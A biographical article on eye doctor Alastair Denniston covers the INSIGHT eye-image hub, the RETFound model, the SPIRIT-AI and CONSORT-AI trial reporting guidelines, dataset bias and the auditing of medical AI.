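# Alastair Denniston: eye doctor, researcher and adviser on the regulation of medical AI

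## Medical training, uveitis research and the INSIGHT eye-data hub (1995 to the present)

Alastair Denniston is an eye doctor in Birmingham, England, and Professor of Regulatory Science and Innovation at the University of Birmingham. Denniston first researched inflammation inside the eye, then co-founded what is now the world's largest collection of eye images for research, and has since worked mostly on how to tell whether medical AI is safe and does what its makers say. British regulators now take Denniston's advice on AI across healthcare, including through a National Commission that Denniston chairs.

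Regulatory science is the study of how to judge whether a medical product is safe, effective and of good quality, and how to design rules for doing so. In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medicines and medical devices, which can include software. For example, medical device law covers a program that reads a photograph of the eye and decides who needs a hospital appointment, because the program has a medical purpose. Such a product is usually called AI as a medical device. Many of these products use deep learning, in which a layered network of simple computing units adjusts millions of internal numbers against examples until its outputs are close to the right answers. The network learns the patterns of eye disease from the images, without anyone having to describe them.

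A fundus photograph is taken through the pupil and shows the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, in colour. Optical coherence tomography (OCT) shows the layers of the retina in cross-section. The scanner shines light into the tissue and measures how long the reflections take to return, much as ultrasound does with sound.

### From general medicine to uveitis

Denniston took a degree in medical sciences at Downing College, Cambridge, in 1995 and qualified as a doctor in 1997, according to the University of Birmingham's page *Professor Alastair Denniston MA MRCP FRCOphth PhD*. Denniston then trained in general medicine, first in Cambridge and then in Birmingham, and became a member of the Royal College of Physicians in 2000. After moving into eye medicine, Denniston became a clinical lecturer at Birmingham in 2005 and won a research training fellowship from the Medical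 Research Council (MRC), a public funder, in 2006. A PhD followed in 2009, though the same page also lists the degree under 2010, perhaps the year of the award. University Hospitals Birmingham appointed Denniston a consultant in 2012. The university gave Denniston an honorary chair in 2017 and the chair of regulatory science in 2024.

Denniston's PhD was about dendritic cells in the eye. These immune cells pick up foreign material and present it to other immune cells, which helps determine whether the body attacks. The eye normally limits such attacks, since inflammation can destroy sight. Uveitis is inflammation inside the eye, and it often has a cause elsewhere in the body. *Early and Late Complications after Cataract Surgery in Patients with Uveitis* (2023) mentions juvenile arthritis, sarcoidosis and presumed tuberculosis among the diagnoses in published series. A uveitis specialist therefore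 spends much of their time thinking about the rest of the patient's body, which may help to explain the direction of Denniston's later research.

Many people with uveitis develop a cataract, a clouding of the lens. Surgeons once regarded cataract surgery in an inflamed eye as high-risk, or even ruled it out. In *Cataract Surgery in Uveitis*, Agrawal, Murthy and colleagues (2012) reported much better outcomes with modern methods, provided that doctors control the inflammation tightly before and after the operation. A single hospital sees too few of these operations to show how risky they are in ordinary practice. In January 2017 Denniston and colleagues published a study of that risk using a database covering several centres. He also co-authored a report, published the same month, that used electronic records from UK clinics to follow the sight of people having injections for diabetic swelling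 of the retina. Both projects used notes that clinicians had made during routine care.

The other strand of Denniston's work was imaging, on which he regularly collaborated with Pearse Keane, an ophthalmologist at Moorfields Eye Hospital and University College London (UCL). In one paper with Susan Mollan of Birmingham, they tried out an OCT scanner on the arteries at the temple rather than on the eye. Together, the two strands produced a very large number of images with diagnoses attached, which deep learning needs.

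### Founding INSIGHT

Moorfields had already tried this with a technology company. Moorfields Eye Hospital's *INSIGHT* traces the hub to a 2016 research collaboration with DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, which produced an algorithm for reading OCT scans and left the hospital with the computing and the curated data to do more. In 2019 Denniston and Keane founded INSIGHT, the UK's health data research hub for eye health, as a partnership between Moorfields and University Hospitals Birmingham. It was one of seven such hubs with government money behind them and support from Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), the national institute for health data science. (Denniston started a research group on medical AI with Xiaoxuan Liu the same year.)

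In *National Eye Health Week! Meet the Hubs*, Denniston (2019), the hub's first director, gave practical reasons for starting with eyes. Hospital eye services were the busiest outpatient speciality in the NHS, with around ten million visits a year. They recorded data in a more standard way than most specialities, and care for the most common eye diseases relied heavily on imaging. He also argued that, although these visits burdened clinics, every later patient could benefit from the experience they provided.

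Turning that stock into research data takes more work than the word "anonymised" suggests. Take someone with diabetes in Birmingham. The local screening programme photographs their eyes, normally once a year, and sends the pictures to a grading centre, where a trained grader looks for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to small vessels in the retina. If there is any, a second grader examines the images independently, and a more experienced one may have the last word. Kale, Mills and colleagues (2023), in *A Datasheet for the INSIGHT Birmingham, Solihull, and Black Country Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Dataset*, with Denniston and Keane among them, describe what INSIGHT then does:

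- Software validates each file, then strips out the details that the camera stored with it, in case they help someone to identify the patient.
- A small copy of the picture goes through a deep learning program, nicknamed the sorting hat, that separates retinas from photographs of the front of the eye.
- Another program works out whether the eye is a left or a right one and where on the retina the picture centres. Human graders had noted the side for only about 65% of images.
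- The full-size picture goes into a standard medical format, with its pixels unaltered.

The extract that Kale and colleagues describe runs from 2007 to 2019 and holds 6.2 million images from 246,180 people. Ong, Chopra and colleagues (2026), again with Denniston and Keane, report in *Rapid Access Macular Screening and Evaluation* that INSIGHT also removes names, addresses and dates of birth from the Moorfields records, scrambles NHS numbers, shifts dates, and deletes or groups rare values that might identify someone.

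Ethnicity is missing from the routine data for 47% of the 85,444 patients in the Moorfields set, compared with 13% in Birmingham, where staff have been filling the gaps from family doctors' records. Anyone testing whether an AI product works equally well across ethnic groups can therefore use data from only about half of the Moorfields patients. *Predicting 1, 2 and 3 year emergent referable diabetic retinopathy and maculopathy* (2024) describes a deep learning model that was built on screening data from south-east London and then tested on INSIGHT's Birmingham images as an outside check.

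### Who decides, and who profits

When researchers apply for data, INSIGHT's staff first check the applicant and whether the data suit the project. The application then goes to a Data Trust Advisory Board of patients, members of the public and specialists. The hospital that controls the data makes the final decision. Approved researchers work inside a secure computing environment and cannot download anything from it.

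The board began with ten members, who can recommend that the hub grant a request, grant it with conditions, defer it or refuse it. Its terms provide for published minutes, and INSIGHT must give the board an explanation when it does not take certain advice. The Open Data Institute, which helped to set up the board, does not consider it a data trust, despite its name. The stewards of a data trust owe a legal duty of loyalty to the people they act for, whereas the board's members sign a memorandum of understanding and the hospitals remain liable. The board's influence comes from publicity and from the hospitals' reluctance to be seen overruling patients.

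That matters because companies were in the project from the start. The privacy notice from University Hospitals Birmingham lists Roche and Google Health among the six founding partners, with the two hospitals, the University of Birmingham and the charity Action Against Age-related Macular Degeneration. INSIGHT does not ask patients for individual consent. They can use the national opt-out, but it covers research and planning in general, so someone who objects only to companies has to opt out of other research and planning too. The notice includes a promise that the hospitals will not sell identifiable data, but this does not cover anonymised data, which they charge for.

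The hub has responded to worries about this by putting conditions on its deals. Contracts include a payment that returns fair value to the NHS, and Moorfields says it reinvests what the programme raises. HDR UK says approved uses are listed in a public register. Its *INSIGHT eye hub* describes one negotiation in which the company accepted a non-exclusive licence, so it could not stop other researchers from using the same data. A later deal with insitro, a drug discovery company, restricts access further. Eye News reports that INSIGHT's researchers at Moorfields will help the company build an AI model to find signs of dementia risk in OCT scans, and that only those researchers will handle the patient data.

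*Building trust in real-world data* (Denniston, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes patient and public trust as central to the hub's design, but it was written by the people who built the hub. Ong and colleagues report opt-out rates of 5.6% nationally and about 7% in London as of July 2025. These rates are low, but they cover every research use of NHS records and include people who have never heard of INSIGHT. As evidence of public trust in the hub, they show at most that there has been no mass withdrawal.

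Denniston no longer runs the hub. When the founding grant ended in September 2022, Moorfields took over as lead organisation and Birmingham stayed on as a partner. By November 2025 Keane was director. The Health Research Authority's *INSIGHT* entry for July 2025 gives the size as some 35 million images and names only Moorfields as the place where INSIGHT collects data. Moorfields Eye Hospital's *New initiative to transform UK eye health research by linking national data resources*, from November 2025, gives it as "over 30 million", which is probably a looser rounding. It also announces £3.7 million of public money over four years to bring in other NHS sites, including Sunderland Eye Infirmary, and to reach some 50 million images. The Health Research Authority put the whole NHS's output in 2020 at more than 25 million eye images a year, so INSIGHT, the world's largest collection, holds well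 under two years' worth.

### Oculomics: the word and the idea

INSIGHT's founders wanted the images for more than eye disease. Oculomics is the use of eye images, often with AI, to detect or predict disease elsewhere in the body. The Academy of Medical Sciences' *Professor Alastair Denniston FMedSci* says that Denniston coined the term. Wagner, Fu and colleagues introduced it in 2020 in *Insights into Systemic Disease through Retinal Imaging-Based Oculomics*, with the words "which we term oculomics". The paper has twelve authors, with Siegfried Wagner listed first, Denniston second to last and Keane last. Denniston may well have thought of the word himself, but the paper credits the group.

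The idea is much older, and Wagner and colleagues trace it to 1836, when the physician Richard Bright described patients with kidney disease who were losing their sight. The retina is the only place where a doctor can see small blood vessels and central nervous system tissue directly without cutting into the body. Changes in the retinal vessels are associated with the risk of stroke, and the nerve fibre layer tends to be thinner in people with Alzheimer's disease.

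The software then became more powerful. In 2018 a Google team trained a network on fundus photographs from more than 280,000 patients. It could estimate a person's age to within about three years on average, and it could tell men from women almost perfectly, which surprised many eye specialists. It was much worse at predicting major cardiac events, with an AUROC of 0.70. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random person who has the outcome than to a random person who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

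Wagner and colleagues also made a good public health argument that a retinal photograph at the optician's could detect heart risk in people who never see a doctor about their heart. Only 12.8% of people took up England's free heart-risk check between 2009 and 2013, while more than half the population had an eye check in 2016.

### AlzEye

To train a model that predicts dementia or a heart attack from eye images, researchers need to know which patients later fell ill, and an eye hospital does not hold that information. AlzEye, a project at Moorfields and UCL with Denniston among its authors, obtained it by linking eye images to hospital records. Moorfields replaced the identifying details on its images with study numbers and sent the images to UCL. Separately, it sent the patients' identifiers to NHS Digital, the body that then held England's hospital records. NHS Digital found the matching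 diagnoses, removed the identifiers and passed the diagnoses to UCL under the same study numbers. UCL could then match the images to the diagnoses without learning the patients' identities, and Moorfields never saw the diagnoses.

The team did not ask patients for consent because there were too many of them, many were old, and some of the records went back years. Instead, it applied under section 251 of the NHS Act 2006, which allows the use of confidential data without consent where the justification is strong enough. It surveyed 483 people on the idea and put two members of the public on its working group.

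AlzEye is usually said to include 353,157 patients, all aged 40 or over, who attended Moorfields between 2008 and 2018. *Atrial fibrillation and retinal imaging-based oculomics* (2026), which uses the same cohort, notes that fewer than half of them (154,830) had retinal imaging. Under the agreement with NHS Digital, only AlzEye's own team can analyse the individual records, whereas INSIGHT exists to give outsiders access to data.

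### RETFound

The best-known product of this work is RETFound. Zhou, Chia and colleagues (2023), including Denniston, Wagner and Keane, presented it in the *Nature* paper *A foundation model for generalizable disease detection from retinal images*. A foundation model is a large AI model that learns general patterns from unlabelled data, which others can then adapt to particular tasks with far fewer labelled examples.

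RETFound is two models, one for fundus photographs and one for OCT. Both started from a network trained on about 1.4 million everyday pictures. The team then trained them on 904,170 fundus photographs and 736,442 OCT scans, most of them from 37,401 people with diabetes at Moorfields. The software hid 75% of each photograph and 85% of each scan, and the network had to reconstruct the hidden part, so no doctor had to label the images. To fill in missing retina, the network had to learn how vessels and nerve layers normally run, which also helps it detect disease. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* (2026) points out that the network's design is entirely standard, so what it has learned about eyes comes from the images alone.

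The team then adapted RETFound to specific tasks, using AlzEye for those that looked into the future. These are its scores from fundus photographs:

| Task | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Wet macular degeneration reaching the second eye within a year | 0.862 |
| Heart failure within three years | 0.794 |
| Ischaemic stroke within three years | 0.754 |
| Heart attack within three years | 0.737 |
| Parkinson's disease within three years | 0.669 |

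RETFound beat the comparison models on all of these, using a tenth of the labelled data for heart failure. Its scores for disease outside the eye are still modest. For heart attack, it flagged 70% of the people who went on to have one and wrongly flagged a third of those who did not. When the team tested it on UK Biobank, a separate study of volunteers with different cameras and a different mix of ages and ethnic groups, the stroke score fell by 0.16, to roughly 0.59. Age also complicates the results. With the widest age gap that the team tested between heart attack patients and the comparison group, a formula that used only a person's age scored 0.63. RETFound's score held steady as the gap narrowed, which suggests that it had found something beyond age, but its margin over age alone is smaller than the raw scores imply.

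Moorfields lists "detecting Parkinson's Disease up to six years before symptoms appear" among INSIGHT's recent breakthroughs, which is generous given a score of 0.669. *Retinal Optical Coherence Tomography Features Associated With Incident and Prevalent Parkinson Disease* (2023), which drew on AlzEye and UK Biobank, more carefully describes the features as "associated" with the disease. A real association across thousands of people can still be of little use for predicting whether a particular person will develop it.

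Zhou and colleagues released RETFound publicly, and adapting it with a set of 1,000 images takes a little over an hour on a single graphics processor. Many researchers have used it. *VG-RETFound* (2026) combines it with a map of the retinal vessels to screen for early loss of vision. RETFound does not always beat older tools. In *Detection of Disease Features on Retinal OCT Scans Using RETFound* (2024), it did about as well as ResNet-50, a much older network design, at detecting signs of disease. On the clinical use of oculomics, *Translational Applications of Retinal Biomarkers in Chronic Cardiovascular, Neurological, Metabolic, and Renal Diseases* (October 2026) finds the evidence strongest in multiple sclerosis, where OCT gives repeatable measures of nerve damage. It rates most retinal markers for Alzheimer's, Parkinson's and chronic kidney disease as still experimental, partly because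 too few researchers have tested them on patients from other places.

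## Testing the claims for medical AI and writing rules for its trials (2019 to 2021)

INSIGHT gave researchers images for building AI. In the same year, 2019, Denniston and Xiaoxuan Liu started a research group that worked on how to evaluate the resulting products. It began as the Birmingham AI and Digital Health Group and is now called Bright. According to Bright's *Responsible innovation in health and care*, Denniston leads the group, and its members work across the university and University Hospitals Birmingham on the evaluation, regulation and use of medical AI.

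Liu is an eye doctor who also came to AI through uveitis. She qualified in medicine at Birmingham in 2015. For her PhD, which she finished in 2021, she led the clinical testing of an automated OCT technique that detects and measures inflammation in the eye. She was first author of the group's 2019 review and of one of its two guidelines. The University of Birmingham's *Dr Xiaoxuan Liu MBChB, PhD* now lists her as principal scientist and health research lead at Microsoft AI, with an honorary post at Birmingham.

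Melanie Calvert, Professor of Outcomes Methodology at Birmingham, trained as a biochemist before specialising in clinical trials. She studies patient-reported outcomes, which are what patients say about their own symptoms and quality of life. Trial researchers already had two standard reporting checklists, SPIRIT and CONSORT. SPIRIT sets out what a trial's protocol, the plan written before it starts, must state so that readers can judge it, and CONSORT does the same for the published results. Calvert had led work to extend both to patient-reported outcomes, according to *Professor Melanie Calvert*, her page at NIHR Birmingham BRC, a publicly funded research centre. She knew how to get an international group to agree on such a checklist, and neither Denniston nor Liu had done this before.

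### The 2019 review

By 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved more than 30 AI algorithms for healthcare, and several teams had reported that deep learning read medical images at least as well as doctors. To test that claim, Liu, Livia Faes of Moorfields, Denniston and colleagues gathered the evidence in *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases* (2019), published in *The Lancet Digital Health*.

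The team searched four databases for work published between January 2012 and early June 2019 and found 31,587 records. Of these, 82 studies qualified, and 69 gave enough figures to calculate the software's accuracy. Only 25 of the 82 had tested the software on images from a different population from the one used to develop it. Without such a test, software can learn the quirks of one hospital's scanners or patients and then fail elsewhere, undetected. In 14 of those 25 studies, the software and professionals had also judged the same sample, so neither could have been given easier cases.

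The review's two measures are sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom a test correctly flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears. These are the pooled results from the 14 studies, with 95% confidence intervals, which show the uncertainty around each average:

| | Deep learning | Health professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.0% (83.0 to 90.2) | 86.4% (79.9 to 91.0) |
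| Specificity | 92.5% (85.1 to 96.4) | 90.5% (80.6 to 95.7) |

If 1,000 people had a scan and 200 of them had the disease, at these rates the software would find 174 of the 200 and raise 60 false alarms among the other 800. The professionals would find about 173 and raise 76 false alarms. The intervals overlap so much that the review gives no good reason to prefer either.

### Why equal scores were not enough

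The team calculated the averages using the result that showed the highest accuracy in each study. The averages also covered conditions from cancers to eye disease, as Paul Leeson, a cardiologist at Oxford who had founded an AI company, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at the effectiveness of AI*, a set of comments for journalists. An average over unrelated diseases and types of scan gives little indication of whether a particular product works for a particular disease.

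The professionals were often at a disadvantage too. Only four studies gave them the extra clinical information they would normally have, according to the University of Birmingham's *Artificial intelligence may be as effective as health professionals at diagnosing disease* (2019). A doctor who knows a patient's age, symptoms and history may do better than one who sees only the image. Few of the studies took place in working clinics, where some images are blurred or missing and someone has to act on the result.

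Accuracy also matters only if it leads to better care. If software finds more disease but the clinic cannot treat the extra patients in time, those patients may be no better off. Faes said at the time that hardly any trials had measured what happened to patients when clinicians acted on an algorithm's decisions. The results also depend on how common the disease is. If only 20 of the 1,000 people have it, as might happen in screening, the same software finds about 17 of them and raises about 74 false alarms, so most of the people it flags are healthy.

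Much of the press led with the equal scores. One news article was criticised, in an annotated copy on the Princeton University computer science site, for burying the more important finding, the poor quality of the research. But the statistic that critics favoured was also misleading. Denniston said that the team had reviewed over 20,500 articles and that less than 1% were robust enough to give reviewers high confidence. David Curtis, a geneticist at UCL, took this to mean that doctors could safely ignore almost all published studies of AI for medical imaging. Most of the 20,500 were presumably search results that did not compare software with professionals, which does not make them bad studies. The 82 studies that qualified are a fairer basis for judgement, but even among these, only about 30% had used outside data and only 17% had also compared software and professionals on the same sample.

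The review is now dated, as its accuracy figures describe software from before mid-2019. Trials have since become much more common. Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI*, found 65 randomised trials of medical AI from the two years after September 2020. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, found 73 trials of generative AI alone (systems such as chatbots that produce new text or images) up to April 2026. These had 24,150 participants in total, and most of the reports appeared in 2025 or later.

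So Faes's complaint is much less true than it was, though half of the generative AI reports involved about 100 people or fewer and 23% used written or standardised cases instead of real patient visits. Both reviews looked at how well researchers had described their trials, but neither pooled the results to see whether patients did better.

### How SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI came about

*A comparison of deep learning performance* ended with a call for reporting standards for the particular problems of deep learning. Many of the studies it reviewed had left out basic facts, such as how much data was missing, so readers could not tell a good result from a lucky or biased one. Denniston, Liu, Calvert and Samantha Cruz Rivera, who worked in Calvert's research centre, ran the project that followed. It produced two 2020 guidelines for reporting clinical trials of AI, SPIRIT-AI for protocols and CONSORT-AI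 for results.

The team chose to extend the existing guidelines, which many journals already used. An-Wen Chan of Toronto, first author of the 2013 SPIRIT statement, and David Moher of Ottawa, first author of the standard advice on developing reporting guidelines, both joined the steering group of 15. Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, and Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, describe the same process:

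1. **Literature review.** In May 2019 the team searched the US trials registry and found 316 AI trials, of which only seven had published results. It drew up possible checklist items from these trials and from the 2019 review. After consulting the steering group and 19 other experts, it had 29.
2. **Delphi survey.** This method collects opinions from a group in rounds, so that people can reconsider after seeing the earlier results. The team invited 169 people, including doctors, statisticians, computer scientists, regulators, journal editors, company staff and patients. In the first round 103 of them scored each item from 1 to 9 for importance, and 91 did so again in the second. They also proposed 12 new items.
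3. **Meeting.** In January 2020, 31 of the participants spent two days in Birmingham discussing the items and voting anonymously. An item needed 80% support to go in.
4. **Pilot.** Another 34 people tried out the draft checklists, which led only to changes of wording.

The item on poor-quality data nearly failed. In the first vote, 77% supported it for CONSORT-AI and 73% for SPIRIT-AI. The group reworded it after a long discussion, and 97% then voted for it.

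Both guidelines came out on 9 September 2020. SPIRIT-AI adds 15 items to its parent checklist and CONSORT-AI adds 14. Most of the items match, but SPIRIT-AI also has an item on earlier evidence for the AI. The group left out systems that keep learning from new data after release, because it knew of no real examples in healthcare. It acknowledged that it had few completed trials to learn from, but preferred to set the rules before many badly reported trials had appeared.

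### The checklist applied to an invented trial

A trial of AI in diabetic eye screening might assign 4,000 people at random to two equal groups. In one group, software would read the retinal photographs first and human graders would look only at those it flagged. In the other, graders would read all of them.

Under CONSORT-AI, researchers must first state which version of the algorithm they used. If the manufacturer replaces version 2.1 with 2.2 halfway through, the trial has tested two products, and the researchers have to explain what changed and why. They should also say whether earlier studies used the same version, because otherwise a hospital may buy version 3 based on evidence about version 1.

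They must then describe the input data, which here means the photographs, including how many each person had, which camera took them, and who or what selected the ones that went to the software. If every picture came from one make of camera, a clinic with another make cannot assume it will get the same results.

Poor images can greatly change the reported sensitivity. Suppose 200 people in the AI group have disease that needs a hospital appointment, but the software cannot read the images of 20 of them because of a cataract or a blurred photograph. It flags 171 of the other 180. If the researchers leave out the unreadable images, they can report a sensitivity of 95%. But if those 20 people get no further check, the screening programme has found only 171 of 200, or 85.5%. If it sends everyone with an unreadable photograph to hospital, it catches the 20 but also sends people who don't need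 an appointment. Under CONSORT-AI, researchers should report how much data was missing or unusable and what happened to the patients concerned. They should give the same information for the human graders where relevant.

The item on human interaction covers the people who handle the data before it reaches the software. A photographer who retakes every blurred picture may improve the results considerably, and a clinic without one would not get the same benefit, so readers need to know the staff's skills and training. A related item covers how people use the output, for example whether a grader can overrule the software.

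The last of these items calls for an analysis of errors, or a reason for not doing one. In the invented trial, the software missed disease in the photographs of nine people. If most of the nine attended the same clinic, its camera may be at fault. If most belonged to one ethnic group, the software may be unsafe for that group. The authors encourage researchers to compare error rates between groups, but the checklist does not require it.

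### How well researchers comply

Ko and colleagues published the most recent review of compliance in October 2026, and it covers only generative AI. Martindale and colleagues covered medical AI of all kinds, and their authors include Denniston, Liu and other makers of CONSORT-AI. These are the shares of trial reports that met each of the items above:

| Item | Martindale and colleagues (AI of all kinds) | Ko and colleagues (generative AI) |
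|---|---|---|
| Algorithm version | 20% | 23% |
| How researchers obtained and selected input data | 97% | 12% |
| Handling of poor or missing data | 63% | 0% |
| Human interaction with the input data | 97% | 34% |
| Error analysis | 77% | 36% |

Much of the gap comes from the scoring. Ko and colleagues broke each item into detailed questions and gave credit only if a report answered all that applied, while Martindale and colleagues also counted an item as met when it did not apply. When Ko and colleagues gave partial credit instead, the figure for human interaction rose to 69% and that for input data to 46%. The figure for poor data was still only 5%, so strict scoring does not explain that failure. Both reviews found that most researchers do not properly identify the software they tested, which is one of the simplest items on the checklist. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized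 Controlled Trials in Primary Care* (2025) found similar gaps on input data and errors in both protocols and published trials.

Part of the trouble is that CONSORT-AI was written with image readers and similar tools in mind. A vague question to a chatbot is harder to define than a blurred photograph. The name "GPT-4" covers several versions that perform differently, and the company can update a product during a trial without announcing it. The answers also depend on the hidden instructions that researchers give the model. Only 27% of the reports disclosed these instructions, and CONSORT-AI does not require them. Ko and colleagues want an extension for generative AI. That seems right, since a trial can now satisfy the version item without giving readers enough information to reproduce what the patients used.

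It is hard to show that the guidelines have improved reporting. In the 2024 review, the typical trial that cited CONSORT-AI met 96% of the full checklist, including the older CONSORT items, compared with 84% for trials that cited no guideline. But careful researchers are probably more likely to cite a guideline. Reporting did not improve significantly over the two years the review covered. Researchers reported using CONSORT-AI in only ten of the 65 trials and nine of the 74 generative AI reports. The working group had contacted editors at more than 110 journals, yet by May 2023 just two of the 52 journals that published the 65 trials required CONSORT-AI. The World Health Organization, the FDA and the MHRA have all referred to CONSORT-AI.

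### A well-reported trial can still be a bad one

A more basic objection is that a fully reported trial can still be flawed. The researchers in the invented trial could complete every item and score 100% even if they had compared the software with badly trained graders, or stopped before anyone's sight could have changed.

Cruz Rivera and colleagues accept that the guidance does not specify which methods researchers should use. It is meant to let reviewers and readers see what a team did or plans to do, so that they can find the flaws themselves. This is a fair answer, because nobody can criticise a choice that the researchers have hidden, but it depends on someone competent reading the report and acting on it. Because the guidance does not set methods, a high compliance score is not evidence that the AI works, and neither Martindale and colleagues nor Ko and colleagues assessed the trials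 for bias.

SPIRIT-AI can probably do more to prevent a bad trial, since researchers use it while they can still change the design. A team that has to write down how it will look for errors may notice that it has no plan. But outsiders can check the results against that plan only if they can see it, and just 31% of the trials in the 2024 review met the CONSORT item on access to the full protocol.

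### Guidelines for other kinds of study

SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI apply to clinical trials, whereas the 2019 review had mostly found fault with tests of accuracy on stored images. Other groups were already writing guidelines for those. The University of Birmingham lists Denniston as a contributor to four later ones, which between them cover most of the research that comes before or after a large trial:

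- DECIDE-AI (2022) is for early, small-scale studies of AI decision support in live clinical use.
- STARD-AI is for studies of how accurately an AI test diagnoses a condition.
- TRIPOD+AI is for studies that develop or check a model for diagnosing a condition or predicting a patient's future health.
- PRISMA AI is for systematic reviews and meta-analyses of AI in healthcare, such as the 2019 review itself.

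## From research standards to regulation: bias, audits and two Birmingham centres (2020 to 2026)

SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI help people judge trials of medical AI. Long before a trial, developers choose the data from which the software learns. After the trial, someone has to decide whether the product can go on sale, and hospitals have to notice if it starts making mistakes. From 2020 Denniston worked more and more on these stages before and after the trial, through research on biased data and auditing, as a government adviser, and as the head of two research centres.

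### Health data poverty

Health data poverty is a group's inability to benefit from data-driven medicine because there is too little representative data about that group. A program trained to detect skin cancer almost entirely on pictures of pale skin may miss tumours on dark skin, and its developers will not find out if they test it on similar pictures. Denniston and Liu wrote about the problem with three others in *Health Data Poverty* (2021), a paper in *The Lancet Digital Health*.

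The group also examined the datasets that developers use. It reviewed public collections of eye images in 2021 and skin-cancer images in 2022, and its members later reviewed datasets for mammograms, heart failure and COVID-19. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, including Denniston and Liu, 2024) reports the general finding of such reviews that most health datasets come from a few countries, and that their compilers record details such as ethnicity too poorly for anyone to check how well the data represent each group.

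Collecting more data does not always reduce bias. Alderman and colleagues cite an algorithm for allocating healthcare that used past spending to measure how ill people were. Health services had spent too little on Black patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were, and more records of the same kind would not have corrected the error.

### What STANDING Together asks for

Denniston, Liu and their colleagues responded with STANDING Together, a set of recommendations on health data for AI, which they developed between December 2021 and November 2023. The original funding was for work on racial and ethnic bias, but the team widened the scope because the characteristics that affect health, such as caste, matter a great deal in some countries and not at all in others.

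As with SPIRIT-AI, the team surveyed experts and patients in rounds and then held a meeting. The first survey drew 194 people and the second 106. The survey participants came from 25 countries; the project's headline figure of 58 includes people who opened the draft on its website. The surveys removed no items, and were unlikely to, since removal required the support of 75% of voters. In June 2023 Denniston chaired a two-day meeting of 26 people in Birmingham, where they dropped three items and added one, leaving 29.

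Eighteen of these are for people who compile datasets. They should explain in plain language what the dataset holds, where the data came from and what they told patients about its use. They should say which groups are in it, which are missing, and how many people have "unknown" or "other" recorded for characteristics such as ethnicity. They should identify measurements or labels that are likely to be less accurate for some groups.

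The remaining 11 are for people who use the data to build or test AI. Before testing, they should name the groups the product might serve badly. They should then report how well it works for each group, look for other groups it fails, and explain how they will reduce the risk to patients.

*Data Fit for Health Equity* (Laws and Cockburn, 2025) uses the example of a health service that builds a tool to warn staff when a pregnant woman's condition is getting worse. If the tool uses blood oxygen readings from a finger clip, a sick woman with darker skin may look healthier in the data than she is, because these devices can overestimate oxygen in people with darker skin. Whoever compiles the data should disclose this limitation.

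Suppose the developers then test the tool on 1,000 women who did deteriorate, 100 of them Black. It catches 60 of the 100 Black women and 828 of the other 900. Its overall sensitivity is 88.8%, but it misses 40% of the Black women and 8% of the rest. Under the recommendations, the developers have to publish the separate figures, state the danger to patients and plan how to deal with it.

A dataset with half its ethnicity records missing can still comply if its compilers document the gap. Alderman and colleagues intend this, because they would rather compilers disclosed a fault than hid it. But disclosure does not help the people who are missing, because a product with no test data on their group is still untested on them, even if the developer reports this.

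The recommendations are also voluntary unless a regulator, funder or journal requires them. The MHRA's programme on AI devices includes STANDING Together as a tool for identifying bias, and Australia's device regulator and the MRC have acknowledged it. In December 2025, Laws, who helped to write the recommendations, and Cockburn thought adoption still needed work. They pointed to a shortage of practical tools to go with the recommendations and to the cost for health services already short of money.

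### The medical algorithmic audit

Good documentation can suggest where medical software may fail, but someone still has to check. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out a five-step way to do this, adapted from a method that Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues had devised for AI in general. Denniston was joint senior author with Lauren Oakden-Rayner of the University of Adelaide. Oakden-Rayner tried the method on a program that looks for hip fractures in X-rays of emergency patients. MobiHealthNews reported that the program had outperformed human radiologists, so on the usual evidence it looked ready for use.

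The auditors first write down the software's purpose and intended benefits. The hip program had to find breaks near the top of the thigh bone, so that patients could get a bed and an operation sooner and have fewer unnecessary scans. Auditors should also name any outcome so bad that it must never happen.

Next they list what could go wrong, both in the software and in the care around it, and rank the risks. In the hip audit, each risk got a severity score from 1 to 4, where 4 meant possible injury or death, and a frequency score, ranging from at most once in six months to several times a day. The combined score only helps auditors decide what to look at first. Liu and colleagues warn against using it to measure safety or set a pass mark.

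The third step is to collect evidence, including descriptions of the data, earlier test results and, if possible, a way to run the software on new cases. Companies rarely share their code, but Liu and colleagues argue that auditors can learn most of what they need by giving the software images and examining its answers. They give low priority to the original training images, because a network can make almost no mistakes on them and still do badly on new patients.

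Auditors then test the software by going through its mistakes one by one to find patterns, comparing its results between groups, and trying to make it fail. The hip program's mistakes included a surprising number of abnormal bones and joints, some affected by Paget's disease, which deforms bone. The audit team labelled every such hip in the data and found that the program had got 50% of them wrong, against 2.5% of all cases. It had also missed an extremely obvious fracture that a radiologist would be unlikely to miss.

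The comparison should cover more than age, sex and ethnicity. Liu and colleagues describe a program for detecting a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, with an overall AUROC of 0.87. It scored 0.94 on images that showed a chest drain, a tube used to treat the condition, and 0.77 on images without one. The program had partly learned to recognise the treatment, so it performed worse on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

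Finally, the auditors decide what to do. A developer can retrain the software, change the score at which it raises an alarm, or narrow its stated use. A hospital cannot change the software, but it can add a human check, handle certain patients differently or stop using the product. It can also set in advance a minimum level of performance below which it will switch the software off. For the hip program, the auditors recommended monitoring cases with deformed bones more closely, and excluding them if the problem was confirmed. Liu and colleagues warn that exclusions like this can create a two-tier service. They also want hospitals to report near misses to regulators, because another hospital may not have the safeguard that caught the error.

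The hip example is a strong argument for auditing, because an error rate of 2.5% would have reassured almost anyone. But it is a single audit by one of the method's designers, and Liu and colleagues say that findings about small groups need confirming in larger samples. It provides no evidence yet that hospitals that audit their software harm fewer patients.

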